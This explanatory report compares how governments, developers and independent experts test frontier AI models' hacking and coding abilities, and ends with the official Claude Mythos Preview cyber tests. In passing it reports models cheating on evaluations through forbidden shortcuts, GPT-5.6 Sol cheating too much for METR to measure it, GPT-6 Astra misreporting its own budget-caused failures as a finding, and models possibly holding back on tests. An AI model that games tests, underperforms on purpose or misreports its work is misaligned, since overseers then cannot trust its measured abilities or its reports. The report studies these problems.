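# Independent and government tests of frontier AI capabilities, compared as evidence

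## Who tests frontier models, and what a test result can show

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments, developers and outside experts test what these models can do, particularly in breaking into computer networks and making biological weapons, where a capable model could do great harm. These tests, called capability evaluations, do not measure what a model tends to do or what its developer's safeguards allow in public use. Testers often switch off the safeguards to measure what the model can do without them.

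Some test results lead to official judgements, such as a government institute's published conclusion about a model, or a developer's decision under its own safety policy about whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability. An outside tester using different tasks or a different set-up may then publish a conflicting result. It is rarely obvious when such a result should change the official judgement, because two tests of the same model can disagree without either being wrong.

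### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science and technology ministry, is the British government's testing body. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of two OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated network through which a model must carry an attack over many dependent steps. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both models solved it in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved it.

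Governments test frontier models to inform their own decisions. The UK government uses AISI's findings to make policy and in its daily dealings with AI companies and national security partners. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued its own judgement alongside the Zero Energy result, telling all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models had changed their risks. AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests under voluntary agreements with five developers and concentrates on national security, according to Tech Policy Press. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

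Developers test their own models to decide whether to release them and with what protections. OpenAI does this under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, and the quality of its decisions depends on the quality of the tests. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a public coding test it had recommended to other developers. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

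A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that tests under an agreement with a developer or a government. The nonprofit METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, which gave it access to a version without the usual guardrails. Developers want such tests as a check on their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists validating safety claims and guarding against blind spots among the purposes. The practice is growing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026.

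Independent practitioners are working experts (vulnerability researchers, software maintainers, virologists) who try a model, without a contract from its developer or a government, to find out whether it is good at work they understand. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, is a recent but borderline example, because his company sells AI-driven attack testing and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* does not identify its clients. Slater told Axios that Armadin's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the company had concluded that those benchmarks were "useless".

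### One small bug

A harmless example makes the vocabulary of testing easier to follow. Django, a free toolkit for building websites, had a small bug in its check on new usernames that made it wrongly accept names ending in an invisible line break. The fix was to replace one marker in a text pattern with a stricter one, in two places.

The fault later became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 such problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the repair, and are there to detect a fix that breaks something else. The model scores only if every test passes.

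A model has the capability to fix the username bug if it can produce a working repair under some reasonable setup. Elicitation is the work of finding that setup, which might include clearer instructions, permission to run the code, or several tries instead of one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities" after training. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United States.

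A language model only produces text, so another program, called the scaffold or harness, has to open Django's files, run the commands the model writes and return the error messages. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed SWE-bench Verified, found that the score depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw ability.

Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words. A token budget caps how many a model can use in one attempt. The username bug takes few tokens, but a long task can take tens of millions. An attempt that hits the cap counts as a failure, even if the model was one step from the answer.

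A held-out task is one that the testers keep private, so that the model cannot have seen the answer in training. The username bug does not qualify, because the bug report and the repair are both on the open web, but a bug that the testers wrote themselves and never published would. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that NIST, the US standards agency, has launched to run models against test data they cannot have seen.

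### A floor but no ceiling

If a model repairs the username bug honestly, from the bug report and the code alone, it has shown that it can repair that bug, even if it later fails in somebody else's test. If it fails, the tester has learned only that this model, with this prompt, scaffold and budget, did not manage it this time. A genuine success therefore establishes a minimum for the model's ability, but a failure does not establish a maximum. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, describes a claim about what a model can do, without an account of the elicitation, as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

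A model can fail a test for reasons other than inability, such as running out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, an earlier and easier cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Refusals and faulty tools also cause failures, and AISI found both when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own tests.

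Sometimes a model fails because the task is defective. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned, so even a first-rate engineer would have failed.

A test might also understate a model's ability because the model holds back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a model with an ability can behave exactly like one without it, so behavioural tests give no upper bound unless the model cooperates. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, state the elicitation conditions, and leave room for independent parties to do the elicitation that developers cannot do themselves.

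Testers do conclude that models lack dangerous abilities, although failed tests cannot strictly prove it, and some failures are much better evidence than others. AISI plots the score against the token budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the last score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, the failures are stronger evidence, because a shortage of tokens probably did not cause them. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A different scaffold or way of prompting might still raise a score that has levelled off.

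When its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol proved too uncertain, METR used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. This is a sensible way to reach an upper bound, but it is an inference, and a practitioner would overturn it by getting the model to do what METR judged it could not, even once.

One success in fifty attempts shows that a model can do the task, but very little about whether anyone could rely on it to do so. The Zero Energy result is stronger evidence than a single success because the two models succeeded in every completed run.

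### Successes that mislead

All of this assumes that the model solved the task without having seen the answer, and the username bug shows how that assumption can fail. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, only the task's identification number, and the model reproduced details of the bug report and the repair word for word. The answer had been in its training data, and a pass under those conditions is weak evidence of skill at repairing code. OpenAI first noticed the problem when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the bug report did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from Django's release notes.

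Hints weaken a test in a similar way, though less. If the prompt names the faulty file or says that the fault is in the text pattern, most of the work is already done. In a hacking exercise, a planted weakness is a mild hint because it guarantees that there is something to find. AISI treats Zero Energy as harder than The Last Ones partly because it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

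Human help is harder for outsiders to detect. Armadin's four-week sweep of the public benchmarks combined AI agents with additional training and human expertise. The result shows at least what Armadin's people and software can do together, but not that the model they started from can do as much alone.

Finally, faulty scoring can pass work that should fail. Django has two username checks, one for plain letters and one for international ones, and both had the bug. If the tests covered only one check, a solution that fixed only that check would pass. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI identified incomplete tests like these as the main defect in 9.4% of its tasks.

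A model can also exploit weak scoring. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using out-of-scope or forbidden actions as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Every model that AISI checked attempted to cheat in some cyber runs. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing, and they believe that their reported results include no successful cheating.

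METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how cheating is scored. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* gives a plain account of the test. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, over 270 hours when they were counted as successes, and 71 hours when they were excluded, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for that last figure. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

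### Four different claims

Even a clean result is a result about something in particular. Disputes over AI capabilities often run together four claims that need different evidence.

The weakest thing a test result can show is that the model can do part of a task. For example, it can correct a faulty line of code in Django when it is shown the line. Security tests at this level usually use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Each task typically isolates one or two skills.

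A stronger claim is that the model can do the whole task alone. For the bug, it would have to start from the report, find the fault among all of Django's files, and fix it without breaking anything else. Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack alone, and the Zero Energy result is evidence of this kind.

A model's score when working alone can't show whether it helps people. Testing that requires comparing people who use the model with people who don't. For example, one group of programmers works on the bug with the model and another with only an internet search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. The model might save an expert an afternoon without being able to finish the repair alone. Even a model that can finish it might be little use to a beginner who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Uplift matters a great deal in biology, because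 somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

The last claim is that what the model produced would work in the real world, against a defended target. The username repair would have to satisfy Django's maintainers and then run on live websites without disrupting them. An attack would have to succeed on a network that its owners are actively protecting. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates capability evaluations from evaluations of real-world impact for this sort of reason. The British government bodies DSIT and NCSC acknowledge in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real performance. Slater went further in mid-2026, telling Axios that testers were "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Zero Energy has since narrowed that gap,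 but it is still a simulation.

If an institute reports that a model crossed a simulated network and a practitioner finds the same model useless against a real one, both may be right. The institute has reason to reconsider only if the practitioner's report bears on the claim the institute made, or on a claim its judgement depends on. If it does, the next step is to compare how each side ran its test.

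## How prompts, tools, budgets and private tasks change a score

Anyone who tests a model has to choose a scaffold, a prompt, a token budget, a number of attempts and a set of tasks, and decide whether to leave the safeguards on and whose computers to use. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found in 2024 that on some tasks these choices matter more than the model version. In the same year, two teams of security researchers reran published hacking tests on which models had done badly, using a different set-up, and got much higher scores.

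### Two low scores overturned

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, released in 2024, included tasks that required a model to find and exploit memory errors in small artificial programs. A memory error lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. The best scores in Meta's paper, out of a possible 1, were 0.05 on buffer overflow tasks and 0.24 on advanced memory corruption tasks. Meta concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

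Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. Meta gave the model a whole program and asked for only an answer, with no reasoning and no chance to try anything out. Human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it. Glazunov and Brand built a framework called Naptime that let the model do the same by reasoning at length, browsing the code, running small calculations and watching the target program run. Naptime checked each answer automatically and allowed up to 20 independent attempts. The top scores rose to 1.00 and 0.76.

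On the buffer overflow tasks, Naptime's tools raised the score of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, far more than repeated attempts did. The model scored 0.02 when Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's set-up, and 0.20 when given 20 attempts. With Naptime's tools, it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. But the older GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools. After 20 attempts it scored 0.19 without them and 0.21 with them. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from a complex environment. If so, a tester can't correct for a weak scaffold by adding the same amount to every model's score.

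Glazunov and Brand report that some of the memory corruption programs had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. With that solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score after 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. This was still well above the 0.32 it scored in 20 attempts without Naptime.

They overturned Meta's scores but largely agreed with its practical conclusion, and thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to a security researcher's daily work. A test like this always contains a bug that can be reached in a known way, whereas much of real research is working out where to look.

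The other case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks taken from a practice site for high-school students. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of the 81 tasks it tried, or 29%. Another team later reported 72 out of 100 with a specially designed scaffold called EnIGMA. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then reported 81 out of 85, or 95%. That test used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o to do the work and o1-preview to plan it, with up to five attempts at each task.

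Their changes were ordinary. They let the model see its full session history, take more turns, use preinstalled standard tools, and stop to plan. They also required it to give its commands in a fixed format. When they undid these changes one at a time, the model solved at most eight fewer tasks each time, so no single change explains the result.

The jump from 29% to 95% overstates what the set-up achieved, because the models and task lists also differed. EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100 tasks. Palisade dropped 15 of those tasks, mostly because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available, and EnIGMA's score on the remaining 85 might have been as high as 85%. Palisade's own figures allow a fairer comparison, with the same model and tasks. With something close to the benchmark's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 within ten. With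 the improved set-up, and without o1-preview's planning, it solved 78 within five.

Some of those successes may have come from memorised flags. Palisade's agents occasionally submitted the flag from a different task, and when the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. They concluded that part of the benchmark had probably been in the training data, but that the improvement was still real. The GPT-4o comparison supports that the improvement was real, since the model had the same training data in both set-ups.

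Palisade declared InterCode-CTF saturated (too easy to tell strong models apart) and called for harder sets. One harder set, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), already existed, with 40 tasks from professional competitions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) listed Cybench as a historical benchmark. CAISI was by then using tests such as ExploitBench, in which a model gets real vulnerabilities from Chrome's JavaScript engine and must build working attacks on them. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

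### Scaffolds

CAISI runs most of its multi-step tests with one plain scaffold, the standard agent in Inspect, AISI's testing software. The agent reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. Using the same scaffold for every model lets CAISI compare them without differences in scaffold tuning affecting the results, but it probably understates what each model can do. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding problems that includes the Django username bug, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget.

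Developers have more reason than outside testers to tune a test setup, and they know more about how to do it. For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in its own harness and changed two settings to better match real-world performance. It also reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. These are reasonable ways to look for a model's best performance, but the results aren't directly comparable with CAISI's because the two organizations didn't run the same test.

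Practitioners tend to build a scaffold for the job, as Project Zero did, and some compare several, as the code-security company Semgrep did with GLM-5.2. If a tester changes the model and the scaffold together, nobody can tell which of them raised the score. This problem affects the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which gives results from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolding, so the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

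More elaborate scaffolds are not always better. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, with no scaffold and with three different ones. Two scaffolds barely changed the average score. The third split each question into parts for several workers and lowered the average by 7.3 percentage points. It dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question, so most of the workers answered a different question from the one on the test. The benchmarks measured safety properties such as bias and truthfulness, so the numbers don't carry over to hacking or biology, but the same kind of failure could affect any test.

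The averages also hid large differences between models. On one set of questions, about whether a model flatters its user, that third scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Testing every model in the same scaffold is fair in one sense, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others, a difficulty Naptime also ran into with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

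### Prompts

For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2. The prompt only tells the model to format its response as an explanation, then the exact answer, then a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. A tester who hadn't read Z.ai's documentation would have unknowingly reported the lower scores.

Glazunov and Brand saw a much larger effect from one sentence. Meta's original prompt didn't say that solving the buffer overflow tasks required exploiting a memory error, and at first theirs didn't either. When they told Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash model that it had to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Whether the added sentence counts as elicitation or a hint depends on what the score is used to claim. If the claim is about what attackers could do with the model, the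 sentence is elicitation, because real attackers know they are looking for a vulnerability and would say so. Without it, the test partly measured whether the model could guess what the tester wanted. The sentence would have been a hint if it had said where the vulnerability was.

Question format also affects scores. Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. On a general knowledge test included as a check, models scored 9.2 points higher with the options. Part of that difference may come from the grading, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones.

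When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark called FrontierCode, it gave the model instructions such as to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary files. These were similar to some of the instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI says it did not optimise the prompt for the test. It published the prompt, so another tester can run the benchmark without it.

### Tokens and attempts

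AISI measured the effect of the token budget in a 2026 paper on two cyber ranges, which covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. That gain requires money for more tokens but no technical skill, so a test with a low budget is a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

Budgets are hard to compare between testers because they don't all count tokens the same way. A scaffold typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the model reads the same text repeatedly. CAISI accounts for this with a weighted count, in which each output token counts as 1, each unique input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, including repeats, adds another 0.02.

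Suppose a model working on a bug writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 different ones, and that repetition brings its total input to 10 million. CAISI counts this as 100,000 + 46,000 + 200,000, or 346,000 weighted tokens. That is within the 500,000 CAISI allows for a SWE-bench problem, although the raw count is 10.1 million. CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens on capture-the-flag tasks could therefore also allow a much higher raw count. Token counting was later the subject of a public dispute over Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

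A tester who overlooks the token budget can mistake a problem with the set-up for a property of the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run a small pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

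Extra attempts also raise scores. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model has almost no chance of solving some tasks however often it tries. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have raised its score to about 96%.

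The right figure depends on who could use the model, and for what. The best result from many tries matters to an attacker who can check at once whether an attack has worked and who loses nothing by failing. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the single-attempt score is more informative. OpenAI publishes both for SRE-Bench, so readers can choose. CAISI's budgets limit the length of an attempt, and its tables give average success rates, which are closer to the single-attempt figure.

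### Safeguards and hosting

CAISI distinguishes system-level safeguards, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, from model-level safeguards, which are refusals the developer has trained into the model itself. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off, but it left the trained refusals in place on every model. Refusals could therefore still have lowered some scores, so even these results may slightly understate what the models can do.

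OpenAI also switched off its production safeguards to measure GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Irregular, a security company that tests models, did the same when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* warns against treating the result as a direct measure of how people could misuse the public version.

The reverse warning applies to practitioners, who often have only the public version. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra would refuse to write a demonstration attack for a vulnerability. A researcher who asked for one and got nothing useful would have learned how the product behaves, but would have no grounds for disputing OpenAI's claim about the underlying model. But if the public version wrote the attack despite its safeguards, the underlying model must have the ability.

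Outsiders and institutes can test open-weight models on more equal terms, because anyone can download the parameters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers instead of through Z.ai's service. It warns that tests run through the developer's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. A wrong setting can also weaken a self-hosted model without the tester noticing. CAISI used a compressed version with less precise numbers, because that seemed to be what Z.ai served to users. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor its configuration had noticeably weakened the model.

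An outsider can't do this check on a closed model. OpenAI says it ran its GPT evaluations in its research environment or through its programming interface, and that results may differ slightly from those of ChatGPT, which has different instructions and tools. A practitioner who gets a lower score in ChatGPT can't tell whether those differences caused it.

### Private and recent tasks

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that this might be partly due to old vulnerabilities in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original.

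The whole drop can't be attributed to memory, because the two sets are scored differently. On the new set, OpenAI reports how often the model achieved arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any instructions the attacker chooses. The original set, as CAISI describes it, also gives credit for lesser steps along the way. The recent vulnerabilities might also have been harder. The results on the new set do show that Astra could exploit more than old vulnerabilities and that its lead over Sol did not depend on them. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

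New tasks soon stop being new to models, so some testers keep theirs private. CAISI wrote its own software test, PortBench, and has never released it. The model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language, and CAISI scores the new version on tests the model hasn't seen. But outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes. OpenAI could find the broken problems in SWE-bench Verified because that benchmark was public, and a private one may contain similar faults that only its owner can notice.

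Meta had tried a third way with CyberSecEval 2, by generating artificial programs that no model could have seen. That dealt with memorisation, but the generator also produced the easy solution that inflated the first Naptime scores. Project Zero's researchers caught it by reading through what the models had done.

### Putting many tests on one scale

With this many benchmarks, testers want a single number for each model. Averaging percentages works badly because ten extra points on an easy test don't mean the same as ten on a hard one. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing that estimates students' ability and question difficulty together.

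CAISI gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of success on a task when its ability, $\theta$, equals the task's difficulty, $\delta$. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\theta-\delta}$, so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales ability so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

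Take a task that a weaker model solves 20% of the time. Its odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, which is a chance of 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. Tenfold odds are not a tenfold chance, and the same 400 points make very different amounts of visible difference on different tasks:

| Weaker model's chance | 100 points higher | 400 points higher | 800 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
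| 1% | 1.8% | 9% | 50% |
| 20% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 64% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 94% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

A large gap in ability can therefore produce only a small gap in scores on an easy benchmark. On tasks that the weaker model solves 90% of the time, a model 400 points better scores only nine percentage points higher.

CAISI fitted its overall scale to results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and a separate scale to the cyber results. Old benchmarks such as Cybench still help because they connect today's models to earlier ones that were tested on them. CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. It assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. A model that is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at software doesn't fit that assumption, and the scale places it somewhere between those two levels. The scale also includes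 the effects of the scaffold and budget on scores, so if CAISI's set-up holds one model back more than another, the statistics can't correct for the difference.

### Tasks that experts set

Epoch AI has examined what its own combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, leaves out. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports close overall scores for GPT-6 Astra (166) and Claude Fable 5.1 (164). Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but it scored 164 on software, below Fable's 167.

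In October 2026, Epoch then tested six of the models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected all of that work or sent it back for revision. They also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

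Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but on Epoch's tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

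Two models may tie on an index and differ by 17 points at work because benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark. Hong and colleagues found in October that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that take judgement. Two models could be equally good at the first kind and differ widely at the second. Epoch marked the work by hand, which was probably wise, since the November models chose their own output over better work by humans. Still, the marks reflect one employer's idea of good work, and with as few tasks as the October round had, two or three assignments that happened to suit Fable could account for much of the gap.

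Another test built with experts put the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis had made with 14 specialist partners, in fields including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, while Epoch chose its own staff's everyday work. The two rankings are compatible, and neither would settle which model is more dangerous.

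In tests of dangerous abilities, the same model can score near the bottom of the range or at the top, depending on the tasks. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol three sets of hacking tasks. The model solved all 22 medium and hard challenges in a set called Atomic at least once, and 7 of 11 long attack scenarios. In FrontierCyber, where the targets include real software, it solved 19 of 197 challenges, just under 10%. Either the first or the last result alone would give a badly misleading picture of the model.

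FrontierCyber was still hard enough to measure progress when a stronger model arrived. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a sharp increase in capability, including attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any elite challenges. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer show whether the next model is better.

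### Weak settings in academic papers

Academic researchers also publish many tests of AI models in medicine, law, education and other fields, and officials may see their conclusions first. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026. On Epoch's index, the models in the median paper were 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of testing. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

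Most of the papers don't give a test date, so the audit had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may be more careful in other ways, so the smaller figure may not hold for the rest, but the larger figure is less certain than its decimal places imply.

The audit's findings about what the papers disclose and claim don't depend on those estimates. Of the abstracts, 52.5% drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was turned on. *Frontier Lag* gives an invented but typical example. A team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and outdated model, without tools, reasoning or web search. The abstract states that language models fail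 at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it.

Small handicaps can also compound. If nine choices each lower a model's performance by 5%, and the losses multiply, the test shows 63% of what the model can do. At 10% each, it shows 39%. The audit calls this a simplification, since a good choice can make up for a poor one elsewhere.

The audit did not rerun any of the experiments, so it does not prove the papers wrong about the models they tested or about newer ones. An institute weighing such a paper against its own judgement would need to know at least which model the researchers tested, when, and with what settings. Only 18.4% of the full papers explicitly gave the test date.

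## Claude Mythos Preview: the official cyber tests and the attempts to deflate them

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It gave access only to selected technology and security companies because it feared the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). AISI published a test of the model the same month. Several security companies without access to Mythos tested whether cheaper models could do the same work.

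The dispute that followed mixed the question of what Mythos Preview can do with the question of whether other models could already do it. The second question matters because withholding a model protects nobody if models with the same abilities are already on sale.

### Anthropic's claims

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. A flaw is a mistake in the code, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee an exploit, because many real flaws are too difficult for anyone to exploit.

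Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and test its guesses. To spread the search, Anthropic had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then started a separate copy on each file, most promising first. A final copy checked whether the reported bugs were real and important. Nobody told the model which function to look at or what kind of flaw to expect.

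Sceptics later used two of the finds as test cases. In FreeBSD, a free operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw that let anyone on the internet take full control of a machine running a common file-sharing service. It then wrote a working attack with no human help after the first request. Another company had already shown that Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. The other find was a subtle 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total.

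The biggest gains were in building exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them that way. Its only successful attacks on the kernel started from an ordinary user's account on the machine.

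Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published hashes (digital fingerprints) of some of the withheld reports. These will let readers confirm later that the reports existed in April, but they can't show that the reports are correct. AISI's test was valuable partly because it didn't depend on the withheld material.

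### AISI's April test

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. The score shows that the model can do difficult parts of an attack.

AISI used two cyber ranges to test whole attacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the first, The Last Ones, as a simulated corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control of the network. The second, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

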